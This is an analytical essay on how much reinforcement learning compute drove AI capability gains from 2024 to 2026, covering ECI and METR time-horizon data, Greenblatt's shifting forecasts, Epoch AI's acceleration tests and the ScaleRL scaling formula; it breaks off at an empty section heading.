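OpenAI reported that outside experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. The December test scores had implied a larger improvement. The rise from 78% to 87.7% on GPQA Diamond meant 44% fewer wrong answers, and the rise from 48.9% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified meant 45% fewer failures. Those scores came from the preview, so the change of version may explain part of the gap. Real tasks also tend to be less well defined than test questions.

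On METR's tasks, by contrast, o3 did better than its ECI gain would suggest. Its time horizon was 2.4 times o1's, and at 80% reliability it was 20 minutes, up from o1's 6. Its tool training is a plausible explanation, because METR's tasks require a model to work through a command line, which R1 had struggled to do.

### Grok 4 and the tenfold increase in RL

Grok 4 is the closest thing to a public test of raising RL to the scale of pretraining. The amount of pretraining seems to have stayed the same. A launch slide showed equal pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI charged developers the same price for both. Grok 4's ECI gain of 7.8 points is the largest of the four models.

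Some of that gain probably came from earlier RL. xAI had already used RL to train one version of Grok 3, called Grok 3 Reasoning, to think longer. Epoch AI's entry for Grok 3 is dated April 2025, when xAI opened the model to developers, and most likely refers to the other, ordinary version. If so, the 7.8 points include the gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model, and the final tenfold increase accounts for only part of them. Grok-3 mini, a smaller reasoning model, has an ECI of 141.0 (138.5–142.8). The gain over that score is 5.9 points, though that comparison is also imperfect because the models differ in size.

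xAI also widened its range of training problems and, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* points out, trained Grok 4 to use tools, which it had not done with Grok 3. It reported a sixfold improvement in training efficiency as well, but its wording leaves unclear whether this came on top of the tenfold increase. If it did, the RL stage had the effect of a sixtyfold increase, and the gain per tenfold increase would be little more than half as large as it looks.

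Grok 4's results drew the most attention from forecasters. It scored 146.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), level with o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Epoch AI does not count it among the models that set a new ECI high at release. In METR's tests, Grok 4's time horizon at 50% reliability was 109 minutes (48–235), somewhat longer than o3's, but at 80% reliability it was only about 15 minutes, compared with 20 for o3.

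On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double the 8.6% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and far above o3. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, it finished with an average of $4,694, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for human participants. xAI's most prominent scores came from Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on each question. It scored 50.7% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 61.9% on the proofs of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Both scores reflect extra inference compute as well as RL.

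OpenAI has never said how much RL o3 received, so it is unclear whether Grok 4's drawing level with o3 was a disappointing return. R&D World reported that Jimmy Ba was comparing Grok 4 with rival models when he gave the tenfold figure. If that comparison was right, xAI needed ten times OpenAI's RL compute to match o3, which would suggest either weak returns at that scale or much less efficient methods. A commenter on *tdko's shortform* raised the second possibility, that xAI was behind on algorithms and had made up for it with compute. But if the figure only compares Grok 4 with Grok 3, it has no bearing on o3.

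The comparison with Grok 3 is therefore safer to rely on, and it supports the optimists. xAI wrote that performance rose smoothly throughout the training run, and its model went from 3.6 points behind o1 to level with o1's successor. The comparison also shows that one developer's model can improve a lot without advancing the frontier.

### GPT-5 and the claim that scaling had failed

GPT-5 appeared on 7 August 2025, and many people found it underwhelming. Some commentators concluded that scaling had failed, while others compared the model with specific forecasts. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that April, had implied a score of about 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, and GPT-5 reached about 75%. One of the scenario's growth curves projected that models would complete four-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks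 at that reliability, compared with 20-minute tasks for o3.

The numbers support the complaint that GPT-5 was a small step from o3. Its ECI gain was the smallest of the four, and it scored only about 3 points higher on SWE-bench than the o3 preview had eight months earlier. The numbers also support Greenblatt's judgement that the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 had failed.

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5, though, may have come from its name. People remembered GPT-4 as a great leap and expected another. GPT-5 did score almost 24 points higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which Epoch AI puts at 126.2. That gain was about eight times its gain over o3, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names, including o1 and o3.

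The claim that scaling had failed is harder to defend, because GPT-5 was a poor test of it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Greenblatt likewise thought that its base model was probably not much better than earlier ones, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from further RL than from further pretraining. A small gain without a larger base model is weak evidence of what a larger one would have brought. It is almost as weak as evidence about RL, since OpenAI did not disclose how much RL compute GPT-5 used. A reader replying to Greenblatt suggested instead that OpenAI had aimed for the smallest and cheapest model that could match its competitors.

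Unlike the critics, METR said in its *June–August 2025 progress report* that autonomous capabilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. GPT-5's measured time horizon was also somewhat too low, because spurious failures had reduced it from a possible 161 minutes to 137, as the thread on *tdko's shortform* noted.

These measurements were weak evidence for either side. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of 2025. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had completed none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

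When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, o3's horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121 (74–201) and GPT-5's from 138 to 214 (117–480). GPT-5's horizon was now 1.8 times o3's, up from 1.5 times on the old tasks. This counted against the critics, because it showed that GPT-5 had been a larger improvement on long software tasks than was apparent in August 2025. The January values were not final, as METR corrected a further mistake in its calculations that March.

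### Whether the trajectory continued

For Brown's statement, the fairest comparison is between OpenAI's own successive models. The table continues the series into 2026, again with Epoch AI's values.

| Step | Days between releases | ECI gain | Gain per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o1 | 96 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| o1 to o3 | 120 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
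| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The first row makes the early pace look faster than it was, because o1-preview was an unfinished version of o1. After that, the gains shrank until GPT-5 and then recovered, though the dip may not be real, since the confidence intervals on most of these models are several points wide. By March 2026 the results no longer fitted the view that the method was reaching its limits, which had been a reasonable conclusion in August 2025.

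Wei was right about how often new models would appear. OpenAI kept releasing improved models every three or four months, whereas GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. His explanation is less certain, because OpenAI has not said how much of the improvement after o3 came from RL rather than from new base models, better data or changes in how the models use tools.

The forecast in *o3 oh my* also did well. Repeating the 4.4-point gain from o1 to o3 required a score of about 151.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that, scoring 153.1 on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed in December. These releases came about seven and eight months after o3, which had itself come out four months after o1.

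## Whether progress sped up after reasoning models arrived

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reversed his view of the pace of AI progress twice between early 2025 and spring 2026, each time publishing his reasons and numbers. He first expected faster progress than occurred, then slower. Both errors are relevant to how much RL contributed.

### Greenblatt's forecasts in 2025

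When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Greenblatt saw three reasons why AI progress might be unusually fast in 2025, which he listed the following July in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025). First, companies still used little compute for RL and could multiply it quickly. Second, OpenAI had perhaps concentrated on problems that a model answers in one go, so RL on agentic software engineering, where a model works through many steps with tools, might bring rapid improvement. Third, some large pretraining runs had perhaps gone wrong for accidental reasons that companies would soon fix. These arguments were the basis for thinking that the time horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025.

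By July he doubted all three. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had performed somewhat worse than he would have expected if there were an easy way to get a massive gain from RL on agentic tasks, so Anthropic, at least, had not found one. He had not seen a model that was much better because of its pretraining. He had also come to think that OpenAI trained o3 on software engineering more than he had assumed, so o3's score already included some of the easy gain he was expecting. He gave Grok 4 little weight because xAI might have done the scaling badly.

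He then forecast GPT-5's time horizon. Time horizons had been doubling every four months in 2024 and 2025, and o3, with a horizon of 1.5 hours, had come out about four months earlier, so GPT-5 would reach 3 hours if the trend held. He lowered this to 2.75 hours because he thought GPT-5 was more likely to fall below the trend than above it. A horizon of more than 6 hours, two doublings from o3, would have made the case for very fast progress credible again. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

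After GPT-5 was released, Greenblatt worked out how quickly time horizons had been growing. The table also converts each doubling time into growth per year. Its last row is a figure he gave in 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| His forecast for the next two years | 170 days | 4.4-fold |
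| All of 2025, as he saw it in 2026 | 3.5 months | 10.8-fold |

Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the long-run average. But he thought the data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old rate. His forecast of 170 days falls between these two interpretations and would put two-week horizons at around the start of 2028.

He also lowered his odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, but his odds for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. The earlier date seemed to require models that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, so the length of tasks models could do would have to double every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance, and expected getting from such models to full automation to take more than another year.

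The idea of a single jump at o3 depended on METR's old task set. On those tasks, the step from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of roughly 200 days, which looks like a return to the old rate. On the larger January 2026 set, it implies roughly 140 days, so most of the apparent slowdown disappears, though neither figure is precise. GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks is 1.8 times o3's, so Greenblatt's July forecast was about right on the ratio between the two models. He had predicted 2.75 hours for GPT-5 and used 1.5 hours for o3.

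### Better training problems and the trend

Some people who had expected a leap from RL replied that companies had scaled up the compute but used poor RL environments, and that performance would jump once companies had good ones. An environment is a task together with the workspace in which the model acts and the program that scores the result.

Greenblatt answered in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, but not to push it above the trend. Companies had already been improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included the benefit. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which can seem trend-breaking from inside a company, and that progress would slow without them. By his count, perhaps two advances in the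 previous 20 years had been large enough to break the trend on their own: deep learning at scale, and possibly the scaling up of pretraining.

One objection Greenblatt considered was that companies had been botching their largest training runs and would progress faster once they fixed the problems. He doubted that this could help more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, because a company could always train at a quarter of the scale until it had sorted them out. He equated a fourfold increase to about half a year of progress. Another objection was that models would soon build their own environments. He expected this to help gradually, since models would assist people long before they could do the work alone, which he guessed might take them about three years.

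He took the environments seriously as an investment. OpenAI was spending perhaps $30 billion in 2025, so a twentieth of its budget would be more than $1 billion. With $1 billion, it could buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each, and $100 would pay for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time.

This is a good argument against expecting a leap from one improvement that everybody already knows about. Its weakness is that "the trend" could mean a doubling every 210 days or every 135, and over two years the second rate produces almost four times as much growth. Continued improvement in environments may have helped keep progress at the faster rate. If so, the people Greenblatt was answering were right that RL could produce much more progress, even though they were wrong to expect a sudden jump.

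### Greenblatt's reversal in 2026

In spring 2026 Greenblatt changed his mind again, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done significantly better than he expected, and then Claude Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. Time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months (107 days) in 2025, close to the 96-day doubling time he had called unlikely in August 2025.

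Greenblatt had also seen models complete very large software projects, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He built a program to coordinate several AI agents and gave it two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After one or two hours of instructions from him, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project. The code was low quality, and he sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

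In all these projects, a program could check the results easily and cheaply, and the work needed few new ideas. On tasks of this kind, Greenblatt put the 50% time horizon of public models at between a month and several years. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated about 20 times and thought more than 100 times was plausible. He called this underestimate a key mistake in his earlier forecasts.

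He had underestimated how much it helps when a task is easy to check. During training, a company can use RL on anything that a program can score. When the model is at work, it can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and continue until the budget runs out.

The second effect matters so much because a modest improvement in reliability can double the time horizon. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of the steps in a task, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) similarly attributes the sudden usefulness of coding agents in late 2025 to the chance of spoiling any one step having become low enough. A model that can find and repair its mistakes does better still, since most of them are no longer fatal. Greenblatt thinks that each doubling then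 becomes easier than the last, and that models had already reached this stage on easily checked software tasks.

Greenblatt's trial on AI research went less well. He asked the agents to improve something that people had already optimised heavily, and they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue. He thinks this judgement improves mainly through pretraining, or through RL in the particular field, and considerably more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

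He now put the chance of full research automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%. His headline figure of 30% was for a somewhat weaker milestone. After two reversals, his estimate was almost exactly what it had been at the start of 2025, but his reasons had changed. Back then he had in mind a quick expansion of RL. In 2026 he expected large returns from a substantial increase in training compute, "probably mostly pretraining", and from better software for coordinating agents. He still believed that easy gains from RL had made progress especially fast in 2025, but he gave this less weight when forecasting later progress.

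### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Greenblatt's doubling times depended on which models and months he included. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a speed-up more systematically, using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

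Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. Epoch AI therefore tested how well each curve predicted later models. It fitted the curve to models released up to a certain date, measured its error on models released in the next six months, then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. It also checked whether a different curve would perform best when individual models or short periods were left out.

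On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The two-line curve predicted best across these three. It has a one-off jump for reasoning models, then a slope two to three times as steep as for other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it changed abruptly in September 2024.

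The exception was WeirdML, which a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not been using RL to train for such conditions. If so, progress sped up on the kinds of tasks companies trained for, as one would expect if RL caused the speed-up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

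In an update using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the ECI trend at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. By the early rule of thumb of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days, close to the 135 days that Greenblatt found in August 2025. There was also an initial jump. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the fitted line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

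The difference between these two slopes does not isolate the effect of RL. Epoch AI's non-reasoning line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its update counts every later model as a reasoning model. The comparison is therefore largely between an earlier period and a later one, and whatever else changed in between affects the result. Epoch AI points out that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and long chains of thought all arrived within the same few months.

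### Whether progress slowed in 2026

Josh You's forecast that RL compute would soon have to grow more slowly provides a further test of whether its rapid growth made the ECI rise faster. If it did, the ECI's rise should have slowed once the rapid growth ended, which by his numbers meant between January and August 2026.

The next table compares 2025 with the first half of 2026. The first two rows show the highest-scoring model from any company. Some of these are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use extra inference compute, so the last two rows show OpenAI's standard models.

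| Models compared | Dates | ECI gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2024 – Dec 2025 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | Dec 2025 – June 2026 | 7.4 | 15.0 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 | Dec 2024 – Dec 2025 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Dec 2025 – July 2026 | 7.8 | 13.5 |

Progress was slightly faster in 2026 by either comparison. The difference is too small to mean much, because each score has a margin of error of two or three points, but there is no sign of the slowdown.

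Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the trend line rose to 165 by late August. That left the best model about 2.5 points below the line, compared with 3.6 points in mid-November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made up the difference. GPT-6 Astra, which Lee puts at 166, falls inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for any release date that autumn.

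The slowdown had not appeared by the middle of 2026, and the few results since then don't suggest one. This counts against the idea that fast progress needed RL compute to grow tenfold every few months. Josh You may still be right about RL compute itself, since the leading companies have not published how much they use. Its growth may have slowed while something else drove progress, or the companies may have found ways to sustain it for longer. Epoch AI's later estimate put the limit around the end of 2026, so it is too early to judge that estimate.

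METR's time horizons cannot settle whether progress sped up after reasoning models arrived. Wiblin summarizes them as doubling every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. But METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In November Kinniment and colleagues concluded that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

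### How other forecasters did

Greenblatt first forecast progress that was too fast and then progress that was too slow, and both errors were common. In one survey, 421 people made forecasts for 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. AI Digest ran the survey and later scored the answers with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

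Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027* with others, also graded their own scenario. In February 2026 they judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had described. By July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress ran at 1.04 times the speed of the trajectory they had intended to publish, but 0.66 times that of the one they did publish, which contained an error.

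Forecasts made later in 2025 were more often too low. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still mostly underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters on LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025, expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd also predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

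Todd says his own forecasts missed partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last or fall back. He often forecast something halfway between, as Greenblatt had with his 170 days. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI assumes, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first step as only two percentage points of progress will expect too little in the following year.

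The timing of Todd's review makes forecasters look somewhat more pessimistic than they were. Many of the predictions were for the end of 2026, so in October a prediction could already be proved too slow, but one that looked too fast could still come true. The misses are too large for timing alone to explain. Todd's overall forecast was that pretraining, RL, longer thinking and better software around the models would all keep working through 2028. That has held so far, but it doesn't show which of the four mattered most.

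### Anthropic's later speed-up

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the conclusions of an eleven-week study, from August to October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at the company. METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

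METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all companies included, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's later improvement.

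Epoch AI's public scores give a rough measure of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22.4 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic released nothing with a higher score that summer, so extending the second period to 1 September 2026 lowers the ratio to 1.3. The public data support a speed-up at Anthropic, but its size is very uncertain.

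METR thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it was much less sure of this share than of the acceleration itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Outsiders cannot examine most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

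These findings weaken the case for crediting recent progress to RL compute. Training compute includes RL compute, so if the total did not grow unusually fast, RL compute could have caused the speed-up only if Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to RL. Help from AI, by contrast, can improve any part of the work, for example through better algorithms, cleaner data and faster training code. AI may also help build RL environments, which would make RL more effective for the same compute. Greenblatt had considered this feedback loop in September 2025 and expected it to contribute little.

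RL may also have contributed indirectly. Companies used it heavily to make their models good at programming, and such models are useful to AI researchers. On this account, earlier spending on RL helped cause the 2026 speed-up through the work those models did. The relation between RL compute and capability that forecasters drew from the o1 charts would not capture this gain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

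software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If research compute also doubles, progress becomes twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is less than half. The correction gives a larger role to the compute used for experiments, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of that compute went to RL.

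## How performance responds to more reinforcement learning compute

Anyone who forecast large gains from RL in late 2024 or early 2025 had to assume how much a model improves with each increase in RL compute, and had only a handful of public curves to base this on. OpenAI had published one curve for o1 on one exam, and DeepSeek had published the course of one training run. In Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, Barnett based his forecast on DeepSeek's gains, which he described as in line with traditional scaling laws. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% accuracy on AIME, so it could gain at most 22 more percentage points on that exam. *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post, presented o3's record scores as a continuation of the trend in o1's charts, although the scores came from four other tests.

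Nobody had publicly tested how far these lines could be extended. In pretraining, researchers fit a formula to many small training runs and check its prediction against a larger one. This is harder in RL because the model generates its own training data, which change as it learns. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still described RL as lacking dependable rules of this kind. In its experiments with Craftax, a game environment, the fitted formulas were accurate, but the best performance for a given amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

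### The ScaleRL formula and its main test

Khatri and colleagues published the first large public study of the question in October 2025. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of doing RL, combined the best of them into a recipe called ScaleRL, and described each training run with one formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours.
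- R(C) is the model's pass rate at that point, which is its pass@1 averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B determines how steeply the pass rate climbs around that midpoint.

For example, if A = 0.61, R₀ = 0.20, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is about 0.41 at 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 at 16,000 and 0.59 at 64,000. The first quadrupling of compute adds 12 percentage points and the next adds 6. The curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid) on a logarithmic compute axis.

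Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps. The training set stayed the same throughout a run, so more compute meant more passes over the same problems.

The main test fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the first 1,500, when the pass rate rises unusually fast. The run then continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the results closely followed the predicted curve. A similar test on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, successfully extended a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

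The smaller model, though, was already close to its ceiling by 50,000 GPU-hours. With the fitted values for that run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909), it had made 93% of its total gain by then and 98% by 100,000 GPU-hours. The second half of the run can therefore have added at most about 3 percentage points to its score. The successful prediction by Khatri and colleagues was about where the gains would level off.

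Estimating the performance ceiling is harder than it sounds, because the result depends on which curve is fitted to the data. A power law, the usual formula in pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted from 1,500 GPU-hours onward and at 74% when fitted from 5,000. A sigmoid gave 64.5% from either starting point, and the run levelled off near 65%. Someone who fitted a power law to the first half of this run could have concluded that enough RL would eventually solve every problem.

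### What raised the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the whole training setup, and Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it. The table gives their fitted values for some of the larger runs.

| Setup | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid, GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
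| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Three repeat runs of the standard recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, so all three increases are probably real. Longer attempts and larger batches each needed more than four times as much compute as the standard recipe to reach the halfway point, and a developer who compared them on a small compute budget would have rejected both changes. The larger model produced the largest increase, and it outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

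Numerical precision also had a large effect. During RL, one program generates the attempts and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort it. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

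The loss function, the rule that turns rewards into changes to the parameters, mattered for a related reason. The model has usually changed a little between writing an attempt and learning from it. DAPO can ignore tokens whose probability has moved too far in the meantime, while CISPO keeps them and caps their weight. Switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the ceiling by a large margin.

The gains from these improvements do not simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error each time, even when they removed the extra precision or switched back to DAPO. The extra precision seems to stabilize methods that would otherwise become unstable. It makes little difference to a small model that already trains well, though it still helped Scout.

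Other choices mainly changed efficiency, meaning how quickly a model approached its ceiling. They included how to average over attempts of different lengths, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalize long answers. Efficiency matters a great deal to a developer with a limited budget, but improving it only lets a model reach the same scores with less compute. A long-range forecast also depends on the ceiling, because raising it makes scores possible that no amount of compute would have reached before.

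A developer can't count on getting further along a curve just by running the same method for longer, which is a problem for forecasts that extended DeepSeek's curve by several orders of magnitude. When Khatri and colleagues tried a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, it became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many of the model's attempts ran into the length limit. DeepSeek itself had trained for 100,000 GPU-hours on a much larger model, so the recipe does not always fail at that point.

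The formula applies to one model, one set of training problems and held-out problems of the same kind. Accuracy on AIME also rose steadily in the largest runs, but Khatri and colleagues did not try to establish a law for other tests. In runs with small batches, results on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

Another limit is the supply of problems, though developers can reuse a small set many times. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training constant and varied how often the model saw each problem. Up to 25 repetitions did no noticeable harm, but at 100 the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems at the expense of performance on new ones.

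### Why the middle of an S-curve looks straight

The next table continues the illustrative example and compares it with a straight line through the values at 1,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 16,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 64,000 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 256,000 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Someone with data from 1,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours could not tell the two apart. Two quadruplings later, they differ by 17 percentage points.

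The formula shows why. If q is the share of the total gain that the model has already made, then the slope at that point is

gain per tenfold increase in compute = 2.3 × B × (A − R₀) × q × (1 − q)

The product q × (1 − q) peaks at 0.25 at the midpoint. At 20% and 80% of the total gain, it is 0.16, so the slope is still 64% of its maximum and the curve bends only gently. At 95%, the slope is 19% of its maximum.

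Similar curves appear without any RL. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares o1's results with an experiment called *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Both sets of curves looked quite straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. The model in *Large Language Monkeys* learned nothing between attempts, so a straight line on such a chart is weak evidence about how training works.

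Optimists and sceptics could therefore both cite the o1 charts without misreading them. Ord could reasonably interpret the straight line as the middle of an S-curve, but only data from higher levels of compute could have shown whether he was right.

However, o1's curve is straight over about a hundredfold range of compute, which is puzzling because ScaleRL's standard run, with a B of 1.92, goes from 20% to 80% of its gain in about a fourfold range. For that part of the curve to span a hundredfold range, B would have to be about 0.6. OpenAI's training may have responded to compute much more gradually, or the points on its chart may come from runs with different settings. In either case, ScaleRL's values are a poor guide to o1's curve.

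A model's underlying capability can also keep rising while its score on one exam follows an S-curve. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, the ScaleRL formula has the same form as the equation behind the ECI, with capability rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. The score then flattens only because few problems remain that the model gets wrong. A ceiling (A) well below 1 is much more serious, because the model stops improving while it still fails many problems. The ceiling for ScaleRL's standard run was 0.61.

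### Log-linear results in 2026

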